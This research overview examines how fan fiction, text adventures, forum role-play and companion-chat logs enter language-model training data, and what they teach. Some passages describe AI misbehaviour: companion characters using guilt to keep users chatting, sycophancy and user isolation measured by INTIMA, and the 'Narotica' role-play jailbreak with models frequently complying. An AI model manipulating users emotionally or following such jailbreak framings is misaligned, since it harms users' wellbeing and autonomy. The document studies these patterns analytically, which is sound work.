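# What role-play and fan fiction corpora teach general-purpose language models

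## The texts and how a model learns from them

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The first and largest stage of training uses mostly web pages, including amateur stories, text adventures and games of make-believe that strangers play together on forums. Some developers later add conversations with AI companions, which are characters that a company offers as friends or partners.

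Assistants can flirt, stay in character through a long scene and play a convincing villain. They probably learned some of this from stories and role-play, but it is hard to tell how much, because developers also train assistants on ratings of their replies, and companies design companion characters so that people return to them. A clingy reply, for example, could come from a romance in the training text or from a reward for keeping the user talking, and the two would look the same. Researchers have run few experiments on fan fiction or companion logs, so much of the evidence comes from related kinds of text.

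### Four kinds of text

Amateurs write fan fiction about the characters or worlds of existing works and post it free of charge for other fans. One site, Archive of Our Own (AO3), holds over 15 million works, according to Jacobsen and Kristensen-McLachlan, in *Beyond Style*, a critical overview of computational research on the genre. An invented specimen:

> Watson set the kettle down harder than he meant to. "Three years," he said, "and you want to know if I kept the violin."

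In fan fiction, a narrator speaks, and the characters speak through the narrator. Readers of a Sherlock Holmes story already know Holmes and have opinions about him. They will accept the next line if it sounds like him and takes the scene somewhere they want it to go. The line doesn't have to be honest or kind, and if Holmes is about to deceive Watson, they expect him to lie well. In earlier work on three groups of fantasy fans, Jacobsen and Kristensen-McLachlan found that each group's stories had a distinct style that mimicked the original books. Fan writers therefore practise picking up a known voice and keeping it going, which is close to what users later ask of an assistant.

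Some fan fiction also addresses the reader as "you". AO3's *Wrangling Guidelines*, the rules volunteers follow to organize the site's tags, accept "Character/You" and "Character/Reader" as standard names for a relationship. Such a story might begin, "Holmes doesn't look up when you come in, but he has poured a second cup."

In interactive fiction, the player types short commands and the game, by convention, describes the scene in the second person, as Electronic Book Review's *Enlightening Interactive Fiction* explains. Suppose the program prints, "You are in a flooded cellar. A brass key hangs from a nail above the waterline." The player types "take key" and reads, "The nail comes away with it. Upstairs, a door closes." The program acts as both the narrator and the world, and it addresses the player as the protagonist. A good next line shows what the command did, stays consistent with the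 player now holding the key, and leaves the player something to do. When the narrator refuses a command, it is usually because something in the story prevents the action, such as a locked door.

Besides games in which players type, *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) lists games in which they pick from a menu or click on links inside the story. In all of these games, the author fixed the world in advance. Latitude's game AI Dungeon used a language model as the narrator, so players could attempt anything they could type.

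Several people write a forum role-play together. In the form called play-by-post, players write out what their characters do and say, and in *Dungeons & Dragons* one of them, the Dungeon Master, runs the world. A player might post, "Maren tests the rope and hands it to the dwarf. 'You first,' she says," and add underneath, "(Away until Sunday, fine if someone else moves her.)" Players call the first part, where Maren speaks to the dwarf, in-character, and the bracketed note, where the player speaks to the other players, out-of-character. A good post answers what the others have written and leaves them room to respond, and some forums ban posts that decide what happens to somebody else's character.

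*Dungeons and Dragons as a Dialog Challenge for Artificial Intelligence* (Callison-Burch, Tomar and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a model could learn these habits from the posts alone. The researchers collected 896 games, about 58 million words, and used them to fine-tune LaMDA, a Google model built for conversation. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples.) The model read seven turns of a game and wrote the eighth. Shown a scene with goblins and a stranded wagon, the version without game data suggested moving to a Discord chat. The fine-tuned version cast an ice spell and added in brackets, "I'm assuming this is not one of the ones I can't do?" It had learned to write asides to the other players as well as moves in the game. Raters judged that its replies made sense 90% of the time, compared with 81% for the version without game data. They scored its replies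 3.91 out of ten for interest, compared with 3.57 for the version without game data and 4.17 for the human players' own posts.

Out-of-character talk is easily lost when a dataset is built. *FIREBALL* (2023), another collection of *Dungeons & Dragons* games, trained a classifier to separate in-character from out-of-character lines and removed the out-of-character ones from part of the data, on the grounds that in-character text is usually more interesting. That is sensible for a storytelling dataset, but a model trained on the remaining text gets fewer examples of people stepping outside the fiction. The removed lines probably contained little careful negotiation, though, since the out-of-character samples in *FIREBALL* concern health points and a trip to the bathroom.

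Companion chat has one character, one user and no audience. The character is first written as a kind of form. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of intimate role-play with chatbots, uses five fields: a name, a tagline, a greeting, a description, and a definition that holds the backstory and instructions on how to behave. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for AI companions, the description addresses the character as "you". Such a description might read, "You are Theo, the user's flatmate, dry and secretly devoted." When a user types that she is going to bed, Theo might answer, "Already? I saved you the last of the wine."

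On the card, "you" refers to the model, while the "you" with the wine is a real person who wanted to go to sleep. Whether the next line is good now depends on who is judging it, since the user may want Theo to stay in character while the company may want another twenty minutes of chat. The same two sentences could appear in fan fiction, but Theo would be saying them to another character.

### AO3's labels and what happens to them

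A writer who posts to AO3 fills in a header above the story. AO3's *Spotlight on Policy & Abuse* (2025) lists the ratings as General Audiences, Teen and Up, Mature, Explicit, and Not Rated, which is for writers who prefer not to choose. Four archive warnings cover graphic violence, major character death, rape and underage sex. A writer can also decline to warn, in which case the story may contain any of the four, or state that no warnings apply.

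These labels mean that a story may contain certain material, not that it must, so a writer can rate a gentle domestic story Explicit. When volunteers enforce the ratings, they only distinguish General and Teen from everything else, including Not Rated. A developer could use the ratings to help sort stories by explicitness, but they would be rather noisy.

A fandom (the source work) and a language are also compulsory, AO3 explains in a companion post, but the other tags are optional and nobody checks their accuracy. In relationship tags, the punctuation shows the type of relationship. "Sherlock Holmes/John Watson" means romance or sex, and "Sherlock Holmes & John Watson" means friendship or family. Writers can put whatever they like in the free tags. *FICSIM* (Johnson, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the header of a *Star Wars* story, which includes "Hurt/Comfort", "Unreliable Narrator"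 and "Pong Krell is his own warning". Wolska, Schröder and colleagues (2022) crawled the archive for *Trigger Warnings* and counted 9.7 million different free tags on 7.9 million works.

Readers use the header to choose a story and to interpret it. Someone who has seen a rape warning there will be suspicious of a character's tenderness in chapter two.

That warning may be missing from the text a model trains on. Before training, developers run web pages through an extractor, a program that strips out menus and formatting and keeps the plain text. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes how one extractor, jusText, splits a page into blocks and discards those that look like clutter, based on features such as length and link density. An AO3 header is a stack of short linked phrases, much like a navigation menu, so jusText might discard it. This is an inference,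 since Li and colleagues did not test AO3 pages, and the outcome probably varies between extractors. When they applied the same later filters to the output of three extractors, 61% of the surviving pages came through with only one of the three.

Even an intact header applies to the whole work and doesn't show where in an eighty-thousand-word story the violence is. Software also can't fully recover a missing label from the prose. Wolska and colleagues trained classifiers to identify stories that carried the violence warning, using stories chosen to be easy to tell apart. The classifiers scored between 0.585 and 0.798, where 1 is perfect.

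### Predicting the next token

Models read text as tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. During pretraining, the first stage, the model takes in a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training procedure looks up the token that did follow and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable next time. The penalty it tries to reduce is, for each token,

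−log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 2.3 if the model gave the right token a 10% chance and 0.69 if it gave it 50%. The formula ignores whether the token was true or decent. A murderer's threat in a thriller and a line of first-aid advice count the same way, and the model lowers its total penalty by getting better at predicting both.

Genre affects the prediction through the part of the formula after the bar, which stands for the preceding text. For example, the words "I don't want you to go" are likely to continue differently in different genres. After several pages of Holmes and Watson avoiding the subject, a likely continuation is "he said, to the window rather than to Watson". In an out-of-character thread where a player has just announced that she is leaving the game, the next words are more probably "but real life comes first,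 and we can write your ranger out at the next town". After Theo's card and a user saying good night, a likely continuation is "Ten more minutes? It's so quiet when you log off."

A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. It will continue any of those three texts and has no settled character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was continuing a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the model's continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write that convincingly, the model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Marks and colleagues call a character that a model has learned to simulate in this way a persona.

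### From base model to assistant

A base model can already roughly imitate an assistant. The developer writes a document as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model fills in the Assistant's part because that is what comes next. Marks and colleagues describe an early version that began with fourteen sample conversations so that the model would continue in the same helpful way.

Post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, makes the model play the assistant more consistently. It includes fine-tuning on dialogues that show how the assistant should answer, and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and the training procedure strengthens the ones that score well. The scores may come from human raters or from another model. Unlike training on prediction, reinforcement learning can favor a reply because people enjoyed it, even if nobody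 ever wrote anything like it on the web.

Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly refines one persona, the Assistant, from the large cast of characters the model learned in pretraining. If they are right, the stories in the pretraining data matter a good deal, because they supplied much of that cast. The three, who work at Anthropic, say they are unsure how complete this account is. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, raises the concern that longer and more intensive post-training could make models less persona-like, and notes that the scale of post-training grew substantially during 2025.

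### Three behaviours to trace

Persona adoption means taking on a consistent way of speaking and acting, as when a user asks a model to play a pirate captain and it is still in character fifty messages later. A model can also adopt a persona without being asked. A Claude model running a small vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie". Marks and colleagues attribute this behavior to the many human personas in the pretraining text.

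Boundary behaviour covers refusing a request, leaving a character, and respecting a limit that the user has stated. A model can do one of these without the others. It can refuse a request for a bomb recipe in the pirate's voice without leaving the role, or it can drop the role immediately but keep returning to a subject the user asked it to avoid. The four kinds of text also handle limits differently. AO3 puts warnings before the story, forum players use brackets to speak out of character, and a text adventure has a command for quitting. In a companion chat, everything may go through a single channel, so when the user types "stop", it could be her own wish or her character's line.

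Relational manipulation means using affection, guilt or dependence to influence a user. Theo's "It's so quiet when you log off" is a mild case, because it makes going to bed feel unkind. If the user had asked for a scene in which Theo says this to his sister, the same words would only be persona adoption.

Existing tests measure something broader than manipulation. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) sent 368 prompts to four models and classified the replies as companionship-reinforcing, boundary-maintaining or neutral. Companionship-reinforcing replies were by far the most common in all four models. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), which reuses the test, concentrates on four reinforcing behaviours: sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests), talking as though the model were human, isolating the user from other people, and trying to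 prolong the conversation. The last two come close to manipulation. But an assistant that says it chuckled at a joke is also talking as though it were human, and few people would call that manipulative. A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence of manipulation unless we know which behaviours produced it.

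## How much fan fiction and interactive fiction is in web training data

Language models learn from fan fiction. The Organization for Transformative Works, which runs AO3, confirms in *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive* that AO3 stories ended up in Common Crawl, the free copy of the web that most developers start from. Fan fiction probably makes up no more than one or two percent of the text in a large modern training run, and could easily be a tenth of that. Outsiders can't check the figure for the leading assistants, because the companies don't publish what they train on. Researchers have examined open collections of training text, and fans have quizzed the models, but both have given much less attention to interactive fiction.

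### Ways of tracing web text

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that has been copying public web pages since 2007. If a corpus keeps the pages' addresses, anyone can count how much of it came from a given site. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) ran such counts on five corpora and found, for example, that one archive of scientific papers supplied over 12% of the documents in the RedPajama corpus. The Washington Post built a public lookup tool for C4, an older and much-studied corpus. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) used it to find that his blog ranked 106,649th, with 189,767 tokens.

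Counting pages by web address misses stories reposted elsewhere, and it lumps a site's stories together with its comment threads and help pages. Classifiers that sort pages by topic and format, such as WebOrganizer, partly avoid this. Counting by address is also impossible for corpora that no longer include the addresses.

Another method is to search a corpus for exact passages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) did this to check whether answers to standard tests had leaked into C4. For one test, which asks for single-sentence summaries of news stories, C4 contained 15% of the reference summaries word for word. Someone could estimate how much of the fan fiction archive AO3 a corpus holds by picking stories from it at random and searching the corpus for a distinctive sentence from each. The share of hits would be a fair estimate, although a review quoting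 a well-loved line would also count as a hit.

Neither method works on a corpus that nobody outside the company can see. People can instead test the finished model for words that only one community uses, as they did with fan fiction in 2023. In a lawsuit, a court can also make the company disclose which files it copied. That evidence is hard to dispute, but it mostly concerns works whose owners sue. According to Allard School of Law's *AO3 vs AI*, Betsy Rosenblatt, legal chair of the Organization for Transformative Works, says many fan writers don't pursue copyright claims because they lack the money or knowledge, or would rather stay out of legal disputes. Court records are therefore likely to reveal more about published novels than about fan fiction.

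### From BookCorpus to C4

BookCorpus, the first fiction corpus important to language models, was made up of self-published novels. Researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT built it in about 2014 to match scenes in films with passages in books. They downloaded free books of at least 20,000 words from Smashwords, a site where authors publish their own ebooks. OpenAI later used BookCorpus to train GPT-1, and Google used it with Wikipedia to train BERT.

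Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, obtained and audited the original BookCorpus files. Romance made up 26.1% of the books, fantasy 13.6%, science fiction 7.5%, and vampire books, which had their own folder, 5.4%. Romance had a smaller share, 16.0%, of all the books publicly listed in 2021 on Smashwords, the source of BookCorpus. Of the 11,038 books originally reported in BookCorpus, only 7,185 were unique, and six of those appeared five times each.

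The books in BookCorpus are not fan fiction, but a few may well have started out that way. Johnson and colleagues point out that many fan stories have gone on sale as ordinary books with little changed except the characters' names, and no count of web addresses would find these. Bandy and Vincent also worry that, while an adult who opens an explicit romance has usually seen the content note, someone using a model trained on that romance may get similar text without any warning. The same applies to fan fiction.

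The authors had not agreed to this. One of them told The Guardian, "It didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book."

Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) left fan fiction out of *The Pile*, an open corpus of about 800 gigabytes, only because other text was easier to obtain. They estimated that fans had put hundreds of gigabytes of stories online, mainly on AO3 and fanfiction.net, and called this "a significant untapped resource" because most datasets lacked short fiction. Even 200 gigabytes of fan fiction would have made up a fifth of the enlarged corpus.

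They got further with Literotica, a site for short erotic stories, which they had downloaded and processed before deciding to leave it out for three reasons. Without fan fiction, it would have been their only source of short fiction and would probably have skewed the model. It needed more careful checking than they had given their other sources. It also contained a lot of stereotyping, such as racial fetishes, which they weren't comfortable including.

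Some fan fiction may have got into The Pile anyway, because the corpus includes a slice of Common Crawl. Gao and colleagues split the crawls from 2013 to 2020 into 3,679 chunks, picked 22 at random and ran the text through a quality filter that kept about 24% of it. The filter favored pages similar to ones that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. An AO3 story in one of the 22 chunks could have passed the filter, though neither the sampling nor the filter targeted fiction.

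C4 comes from a single Common Crawl snapshot, taken in April 2019, and contains 156 billion tokens. Dodge and colleagues ranked its sites by the amount of text they supplied. Google's patent site came first, and Wikipedia, newspapers and scientific publishers were also near the top. Dodge and colleagues don't discuss AO3 or fanfiction.net, but their ranking limits how much text either site can have supplied. Gizmodo's *Chatbots Have Stolen Fanfiction From a Gift Culture* reports that AO3 held 32 billion words in 2019. If C4 had contained all of them, AO3 would have been about a fifth of the corpus and by far its largest site. *What's In My Big Data?* puts the share of Google's patent site, the actual largest, at under 0.05%, though it is not clear whether that is a share of pages or of tokens. C4 can therefore only have held a small part of AO3.

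C4's cleaning rules probably removed much of the fan fiction in the snapshot. One rule removed any page containing a word on a blocklist, which included "sex". A long story is more likely to contain such a word than a short page. According to totals from Dodge and colleagues, the blocklist removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, so the average page it removed was more than three times as long as the average page it left.

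Many of the pages that C4's blocklist removed were harmless. In a sample of 100,000 of them, only 31% fell into largely sexual clusters. Of the identity terms that Dodge and colleagues checked, the blocklist was most likely to remove those for sexual orientation. AO3 has a lot of gay romance, so the stories left in C4 were probably shorter, less explicit and less often about gay relationships than the archive as a whole.

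C4 also dropped lines with fewer than three words and lines without closing punctuation, which would have damaged interactive fiction. In a transcript of a text adventure, both rules would remove the player's "take key" but keep the narrator's "Upstairs, a door closes." A model would then be trained on a narrator's description of one event after another, without the player's commands that prompted them. The punctuation rule would also remove most AO3 tags that had survived extraction.

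### The Omegaverse test

In 2023, outsiders used a genre of erotic fan fiction called the Omegaverse to examine a closed model. In Omegaverse stories, people are alphas, betas or omegas, an idea borrowed from discredited theories about wolf packs. The genre has its own anatomy, mating customs and vocabulary. The Mary Sue's *One of Fanfiction's Most Notorious Genres Just Exposed AI Program* recounts how Rose Eveleth, writing in Wired, used that vocabulary to test Sudowrite, a tool for fiction writers that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. Sudowrite handled the terms well. According to Gizmodo, it could also write stories that followed the genre's conventions when prompted.

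A Sudowrite representative told Gizmodo that the models Sudowrite uses had learned from online text published between 2011 and 2019. When shown a Reddit post about the test, James Yu, the company's technology chief, compared the training data to "an endless ocean". Asked about paying writers, he said Sudowrite would try a payment scheme if a company such as OpenAI or Google offered one.

The test is good evidence that GPT-3's training data included Omegaverse material, but it reveals little about how much. A model can learn unusual words from very few pages. One fan's glossary might teach it the basics as well as a thousand stories would, and someone typing prompts into Sudowrite couldn't tell which had happened. Writing a convincing scene also requires learning how these stories usually unfold, but a few hundred stories might be enough for that. AO3 alone had about five million works in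 2019, so a few hundred would be a tiny fraction of the fan fiction online.

The words also don't identify the site. *How Omegaverse Came to Dominate Fanfiction*, on Henry Jenkins's blog, describes how the Omegaverse had reached TikTok, YouTube, The New York Times and commercial romance publishing by March 2023. That spread would seriously weaken the test for a model trained today. It matters less for GPT-3 because, if the representative had the dates right, its training data includes nothing written after 2019.

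Gizmodo went much further, claiming that most large language models are built on at least 32 billion words of fan fiction, which was AO3's entire size in 2019. For that to be true, Common Crawl must have copied nearly all of the archive, and nearly all of the copies must have survived filtering. Dodge and colleagues report that GPT-3's filtered Common Crawl text came to about 400 billion tokens, taken from 41 monthly snapshots. All of AO3 would have been roughly a tenth of that. Such a large share isn't impossible, since GPT-3 drew on many more snapshots than C4 and used a different filter, but the Omegaverse test can't establish it.

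### Access and consent

In December 2022, after learning that Common Crawl had been collecting its stories, AO3 added code to its site. The Organization for Transformative Works describes the code as "requesting" that Common Crawl not crawl the site, though people often call it a block. AO3 also limits how fast any visitor can download pages and monitors for bulk collection. It doesn't try to stop all automated copying, because search engines, the Wayback Machine and academic researchers use much the same methods as AI companies. It can't retrieve copies that others have already made.

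Crawlers seem to collect less of AO3 than they used to. In November 2025, responding to a critical article in The Atlantic, Common Crawl said that it doesn't log in to sites or use methods designed to evade restrictions. If so, it shouldn't be able to collect stories that writers have restricted to AO3's registered users. To find stories that models were unlikely to have seen, Johnson and colleagues chose only works begun and finished after December 2022, though they noted that the date doesn't guarantee that models hadn't seen them.

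Despite the limits, a user of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, uploaded about 12.6 million AO3 works in April 2025. The user, nyuuzyou, had gone through the archive's ID numbers from 1 to 63.2 million and kept every public work, which came to most of the archive. Unlike an ordinary web crawl, the dataset kept each story's tags and warnings attached to its text, so it would have been far more useful than anything in Common Crawl to a developer who wanted to sort or filter fan fiction.

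Ellipsus, a company that makes writing software, reports that AO3 filed a copyright takedown notice and that Hugging Face at first complied. The dataset's page now carries a notice that access is disabled. Disabling access doesn't remove the copies that people had already downloaded, and making a new one isn't especially hard. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025), which used an AO3 dataset that has since disappeared, suggests that readers could recreate it with a downloading program from GitHub.

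In late 2026, a developer can still find AO3 stories in Common Crawl snapshots from before the change, or collect public ones slowly with a private scraper. Chatbots wrote some of the newer stories, so a model trained on recent fan fiction would learn partly from other models' output. Fansplaining's *Heated Rivalry is at the Center of Fanfic's AI Reckoning* describes an anonymous document that used leftover code to identify stories pasted straight from Anthropic's Claude.

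Many fan writers are angry about the copying. Gizmodo's writer, who has published around 750,000 words of fan fiction, describes it as a gift to other fans and objects to companies charging for tools built on it. After the 2025 upload, one AO3 user warned nyuuzyou to expect takedown notices "for the next century", in a comment preserved on Fanlore, a wiki about fandom. A Change.org petition asked AO3 to do more against scrapers. Earlier, some writers had responded to the Omegaverse test with a writing marathon called "Knot in My Name", which aimed to corrupt the models by flooding the web with more Omegaverse fiction.

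Rosenblatt's remarks about AI reading fan fiction caused an uproar in 2023, but Futurism's *Is the internet ready for AI-generated fan fiction?* found at least one writer who seemed delighted that a chatbot was absorbing their smut. Allard School of Law cites another commenter, who observed that fan fiction also builds on other people's work without asking, and that stricter copyright enforcement could hurt fans.

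The Organization for Transformative Works has told the US Copyright Office that writers should be able to opt out of AI training. Some of its users want an opt-in rule instead, because many writers don't know that anyone is copying their stories, and others have died and can't opt out. Johnson and colleagues showed that asking authors for permission is possible, at least for a small dataset. They wrote to each author through AO3, let authors withdraw at any time, and promised not to train models on the stories.

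### An upper bound

Since nobody has published a direct count for a leading model, the best available approach is to ask how large the share could be. Smitha Milli and David Bamman counted 55 billion tokens in a corpus of stories from fanfiction.net. Suppose a developer trains on 5.5 trillion tokens and uses every one of those stories once. The share is then

55 billion ÷ 5.5 trillion = 1%

AO3's share is similar. It held 32 billion words in 2019. At the usual rough rate of 1.3 tokens per English word, that would be about 42 billion tokens, or 0.8% of the run. By 2023 it had grown from five million works to eleven million. If the average length stayed the same, that would be about 92 billion tokens, or 1.7%. The two archives together would make up 2.7%, with some double counting because fans post the same story on both. Smaller sites would add a little more.

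These figures assume that the developer gets everything and uses it once. In practice the share is

(tokens available × fraction that survives × average number of uses) ÷ tokens in the run

Cleaning can remove most of the text in a web crawl. C4's cleaning reduced 1.4 trillion tokens of English web text to 156 billion, or 11%. If the same fraction of fan fiction were kept, Milli and Bamman's corpus would shrink from 1% of the run to 0.11%. The fraction kept might be lower under a blocklist, or higher under a filter that favors long passages of fluent prose.

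Duplicates, by contrast, increase the amount of this fiction in training data. A story that stayed online for years can appear in dozens of Common Crawl snapshots, and a developer who doesn't remove the duplicates trains on it repeatedly. This can happen by accident, as it did in BookCorpus, which held about one and a half copies of each book on average.

Developers also repeat text on purpose, by giving sources they value a larger share of the training mix, which is called upweighting. According to Dodge and colleagues, 400 billion tokens of filtered Common Crawl made up 60% of GPT-3's mix, and English Wikipedia made up 3%. At Common Crawl's rate, 3% would correspond to 20 billion tokens, but Gizmodo puts English Wikipedia at only 4.2 billion words, so Wikipedia text got several times the weight of ordinary web text. A developer who wanted a better storyteller could do the same for fan fiction,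 and using our 0.11% ten times would bring it back above 1%. The 1% is therefore an upper bound only for one corpus used once.

In a longer training run of 15 trillion tokens, the 55 billion tokens make up less than 0.4%. They still amount to around ten times the size of English Wikipedia, so even this small percentage can include many love scenes.

The available figures for games are far smaller. The 58 million words of play-by-post *Dungeons & Dragons* that Callison-Burch and colleagues collected would be about 0.001% of a 5.5-trillion-token training run. The web surely holds more, but even a hundred times as much would be only about 0.1%. Private companion chats reach the open web only if somebody posts them. If a model is unusually good at running a game or playing a companion, its developer may well have deliberately trained it on such text.

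## How role-play and companion chats enter fine-tuning data

Several developers of general-purpose assistants report that they deliberately fine-tune on role-play. Some of the dialogue comes from public logs of people chatting with assistants, and some from chats that users of character platforms have donated. Other language models generate some of it by playing characters, and companies' own users may supply more. These collections are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, but fine-tuning datasets are also much smaller. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 was fine-tuned on 1.5 million examples, of which ten thousand role-play dialogues would be about 0.7%.

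### What technical reports disclose

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, generated the responses for "creative writing, role-play, and simple question answering", and human annotators checked their "accuracy and correctness". Annotators can easily check an answer about the capital of Peru. In a role-play, they can check that a pirate captain remembers the name of his ship, but it is less clear whether a response in which he helps the user plan a robbery counts as "correct". DeepSeek's later model R1 probably learned from the same dialogues, since *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes reusing DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data for tasks other than reasoning.

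Alibaba's Qwen3 can either reason in writing before it answers or answer immediately. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists role-playing in the fine-tuning data for immediate answers, alongside coding, mathematics and translation. Alibaba used "automatically generated checklists" to assess the quality of the responses. The report doesn't explain who or what wrote the role-play dialogues, or what the checklists for them contained.

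*GLM-5* (2026) includes role-playing in reinforcement learning. It also uses replies written by human experts, because models that learn only from model-written text tend to become "verbose, formulaic". These replies were for this whole stage of training, so it is unclear how many were role-play.

These reports show that developers intend general assistants to be able to role-play. They don't give role-play's share of the data, and they contain very little about which characters the models were trained to play or what limits those characters kept to.

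### Public logs of real chats

The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI documents its training data more fully. Its general assistant Olmo 3 was trained partly on prompts from WildChat, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). WildChat is a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT's models, and a great many of those conversations involve fiction.

To build the *WildChat* dataset, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots on Hugging Face, one running GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to accept an agreement on collecting and sharing their data, then click OK on a second notice about publication. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the team collected 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses.

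*AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) used a language model to classify WildChat's 573,453 English conversations and found that 34% asked for fiction and 10% were sexually explicit. The explicit share is probably a little low, because the model caught only 69% of the explicit conversations in a hand-labelled sample. About half of the fiction was fan fiction. Pretraining data already contains fan fiction, and fine-tuning an assistant on WildChat adds more, this time as responses to users' requests.

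Most of this is storytelling, with rather little role-play in the narrow sense, where the model speaks as one character and the user as another. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) studied a later release of 4.8 million conversations and found 275,635 English prompts requesting a story. The large majority were for prose. About 43.5% of the story prompts were explicit, compared with 8.5% of WildChat overall.

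In Gupta and colleagues' data, 2% of the fiction users supplied more than 80% of the fiction conversations. The most prolific started almost the same scene, based on the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, thousands of times over several months. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%.

A developer who trains on the raw log is therefore training on the tastes of a small group. Removing near-duplicates would help. Deshmukh and colleagues grouped story prompts that shared much of their wording, and the 275,635 prompts fell into about 91,000 groups, so keeping one from each would discard two-thirds of them. This wouldn't fully correct the skew, because a heavy user with a hundred different ideas would still count a hundred times.

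The free, anonymous access probably also attracted people whose requests other services refused, as Zhao and colleagues suspect. They note that people had shared the link on various Reddit forums. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6% of user turns in WildChat, and 88.5% of the flagged turns were sexual. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, found huge spikes in daily traffic towards the end of the collection period for WildChat's later release. The study excluded everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid activity that didn't look like conversation.

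Among the jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions) that Zhao and colleagues traced, the most common is a role-play. It instructs the model to answer as "Narotica", a persona without rules, to narrate an explicit story in the second person, and to stop after a few paragraphs so that the user can decide what happens next. This is roughly the format of a text adventure. The prompt appears 3,903 times, from 211 users, and the model's reply triggered at least one of two toxicity detectors 62% of the time.

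What a model learns from such an exchange depends on the reply it trains on. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on WildChat conversations up to mid-July 2023, keeping the original replies. The model slightly outscored two similar open models on a general chat test and did particularly well at role-play. Most of the training conversations probably predate an OpenAI update in late June, after which toxic replies became much rarer. The model may well have learned some of the earlier compliance with toxic requests along with the storytelling, but the chat test didn't measure that.

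The developers of Olmo 3 replaced replies by older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with new ones from GPT-4.1. A Narotica prompt could then stay in the data with a refusal attached, which would train the model to refuse the request instead of fulfilling it. Filtering might also remove the prompt. So if a developer used WildChat, we can tell what kinds of request its model was trained on, but much less about how it learned to respond.

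*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the other large public log, has less fiction and looser consent. It contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected from a free website where visitors could chat or compare two models' answers. Visitors consented by accepting the site's terms of use. Most of their questions were about programming, and *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring both logs, also shows that WildChat is more creative. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3.4% of the LMSYS conversations as sexual. Nearly half of the conversations are with one small open model, Vicuna-13B. Zheng and colleagues suggest that developers keep the prompts and have a better model answer them.

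### Logs from character platforms

PIPPA is the main public source of actual companion chats. In December 2022 PygmalionAI, a community of role-play enthusiasts, began collecting conversations to train its own open models. Users of the companion platform Character.AI ran a browser script that copied their chats and the character descriptions, and then sent the files to a central server. Gosling and Dale (2023) published 25,940 of these conversations in *PIPPA*, with 1,254 characters and about a million messages. The script stopped working after Character.AI changed its site.

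Gosling and Dale published only the chats whose donors had explicitly agreed to publication, and they tried to remove personal information. These donors gave clearer permission than fan writers ever gave Common Crawl. But they could consent only to the use of their own messages. Other users had presumably written many of the characters, and Character.AI's model had written the replies. A model fine-tuned on PIPPA is therefore largely learning to imitate another company's product. Gosling and Dale noticed that the bots wrote longer messages than the humans, and guessed that Character.AI had trained its model on good role-play.

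Anime, fantasy and action characters are the most common in PIPPA, which Gosling and Dale attribute to their community's tastes. The median conversation has 10 turns, but the average has 40 and the longest has 11,491, so a developer who trains on every message gives the longest conversations far more weight than the typical chat. Gosling and Dale didn't validate the logs exhaustively, and they warn that some may contain inappropriate material. They don't report how much of the data is sexual.

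PIPPA also mixes kinds of text. Gosling and Dale's sample entry is a survival game called "The Winter RPG", in which the bot tells the player that he is hungry and asks what he does next. The same platform hosts both boyfriend characters and dungeon masters, so "companion data" from it will contain a fair amount of interactive fiction.

Researchers have since collected much more from Character.AI without asking for donations. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) examined 2.1 million greetings, the opening messages that introduce a character. The researchers started from users featured on the front page and followed the links between accounts for six months. They studied the greetings rather than training a model on them, but a developer could collect the same text the same way.

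The greetings often cast the user as less powerful and more feminine than the other people in the scene. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* found a similar slant in the characters themselves, with men making up 87% of the popular ones with a stated gender. A model trained on such openings would get a lot of practice playing a dominant man opposite a less powerful partner. A developer who noticed this slant could dilute it by choosing other characters.

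### Dialogues that models write

Having a model write the dialogues is usually easier. The developer gives one model a character to play and another the part of the user, then keeps the good conversations. Kuaishou's game laboratory did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the characters and a smaller Qwen model as the players, according to the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026).

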